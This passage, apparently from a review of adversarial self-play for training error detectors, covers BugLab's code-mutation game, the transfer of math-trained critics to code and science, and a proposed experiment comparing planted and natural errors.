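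The selector chose from a fixed list of small changes. It could use the wrong variable, swap two arguments of a function, replace an operator such as `<` with `>`, or replace one common value with another, such as 0 with 1. One short example function allowed 63 such changes. Mistakes like these are common in real code and hard to find, although they are obvious once someone points them out.

If $s$ is a program, $r$ a change that the selector $S$ makes to it, and $L$ the detector's loss on the changed program, the two models play

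$$\max_{S}\;\min_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim S(s)}\bigl[L(D,\,s,\,r)\bigr]$$

The detector $D$ is trained to lower the loss by locating and undoing the change, and the selector is trained to raise the loss. In each cycle, the selector proposes five changes to a program. The detector trains on these and the original program, and the selector then learns to prefer the change that was hardest for the detector.

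Unlike SPC and APRM, BugLab does not check its labels. It runs no tests on the selected changes, so a change that leaves a program working correctly still counts as a bug. As with the harmless rewordings discussed earlier, this gives the selector an incentive to choose such changes. The fixed list of changes limits this problem, because replacing an operator or a variable usually breaks something.

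Allamanis and colleagues also altered programs in ways not meant to change their behaviour. They renamed variables, deleted comments, turned `a < b` into `b > a` and swapped the branches of conditional statements. These alterations make it harder for a detector to rely on superficial features of the code. Rewording correct steps could similarly hide a generator's style in SPC or APRM.

BugLab did up to 30% better than the comparison methods on a test of 2,374 bugs that real programmers had made, and it beat a detector trained on randomly planted bugs. This is early evidence that training on planted errors chosen to be hard helps detectors find natural ones, at least when the list of possible changes used to plant them resembles common mistakes.

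The detector did much worse when Allamanis and colleagues searched popular Python packages for unknown bugs. It found 19, but about 98% of its warnings were false, so a programmer would have to read roughly 950 warnings to find them. As with SPC's critic, false alarms outnumber correct warnings when errors are rare, and a test set of known bugs can't show this.

### From mathematics to other subjects

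Li and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of error detection in a new subject. They trained their models only on mathematics and then asked them to find and explain the first mistake in solutions to programming problems. The smallest model's success rate rose from 2.9% to 16.9%, and Qwen3-4B's from 5.1% to 29.8%. When GPT-5 planted the training errors, the two models reached 15.4% and 27.5%.

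So some of the skill carries over. But the trained Qwen3-4B scored 59.3% on mathematics, about twice its score on code, where it still missed or misexplained more than two thirds of the mistakes. Part of the gain may also come from the model learning a general habit of checking what it reads, which could help in any subject without knowledge of particular errors.

Juneja and colleagues tested APRM on SciBench, a collection of university-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They measured how often a guided solver reached the right answer, so the results are weaker evidence about error detection. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, APRM scored 64.0% and a competing method scored 62.3%. With the much smaller Gemma-3-12B, APRM scored 43.2% and a tree-search method scored 47.6%.

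On the mathematical benchmarks, by contrast, APRM raised Gemma-3-12B's average accuracy. The reversal may occur because a weaker solver makes more mistakes in science and so depends more than a stronger one on the detector's judgement, which the training did not improve outside mathematics. Two solvers are too few to test this explanation.

APRM's known failures, such as the misuse of Jensen's inequality, also suggest that science would be difficult for it, because many physics formulas hold only under certain conditions. For example, the formula $\tfrac12 at^2$ gives the distance an object travels in time $t$ only if the object starts from rest and its acceleration $a$ is constant. A solver can wrongly apply it to a car that is already moving without making any algebraic error.

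The generator is not trained to plant such errors, because it alters only solutions from MATH. Extending APRM to physics would require reference solutions in physics and a label check that can determine when each formula applies. SPC's rollout test needs only a final answer, so it would be easier to extend to any subject with numerical problems. It would help little in subjects such as history or law, where many questions have no single answer to check.

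### The comparison nobody has made

To find out whether self-play teaches a detector to catch natural errors, researchers would need to train three detectors from the same starting model. One would train on planted errors that adapt to it, another on a fixed set of planted errors, and the third on natural errors labelled by people. All three would train on the same number of errors and the same correct steps. Researchers would then test them on natural errors made by solvers whose work was not used in training.

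Li and colleagues come closest for error detection. They compared an adaptive polluter with two fixed ones, using the same number of attempts in training, and one of their tests measures how well a model locates errors. But they trained no model on natural errors, and the origin of the errors in that test is unclear. Choi and colleagues trained one model on reference bugs, some of them natural, but they tested how well it repaired bugs from the same four sources, not how well it detected them.

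The study by Ospanov and colleagues has the opposite gap. They test graders on natural errors by other solvers in ProofBench, but every grader was trained on fixed planted errors or had no such training. They could have trained another grader on some of ProofBench's marked proofs and compared it with the existing graders on the rest. That would have shown how many planted errors it takes to replace one expert-marked natural error in training.

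Existing data would be enough to run the full comparison with SPC. Copies of Chen and colleagues' critic 0 could each train on 6,400 critiques, as in their first round. One copy would train on adaptive errors from an updated generator, one on fixed errors from the original generator, and one on natural errors from PRM800K. Li and colleagues' results with GPT-5 are a reason to add a fourth copy, trained on fixed errors from a much stronger model. Without it, adaptive errors might win only because the fixed generator was weak.

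ProcessBench could be used to test SPC's critic on solutions by unseen solvers. The critic is a Qwen model, and its self-play data included solutions by both Qwen and Llama models, so the Llama solver would have to be left out of training. Only the Llama solutions in ProcessBench would then count as work by unseen solvers.

The test would also need enough wrong steps. If two detectors each catch about 80% of errors, it takes about 1,400 wrong steps for a 3-point difference between them to be twice its standard error, or somewhat fewer if both judge the same steps. ProcessBench contains 2,221 flawed solutions across all its solvers, so the Llama solutions alone might be too few. Researchers should also compare the detectors' error recall at the same correct-step recall.
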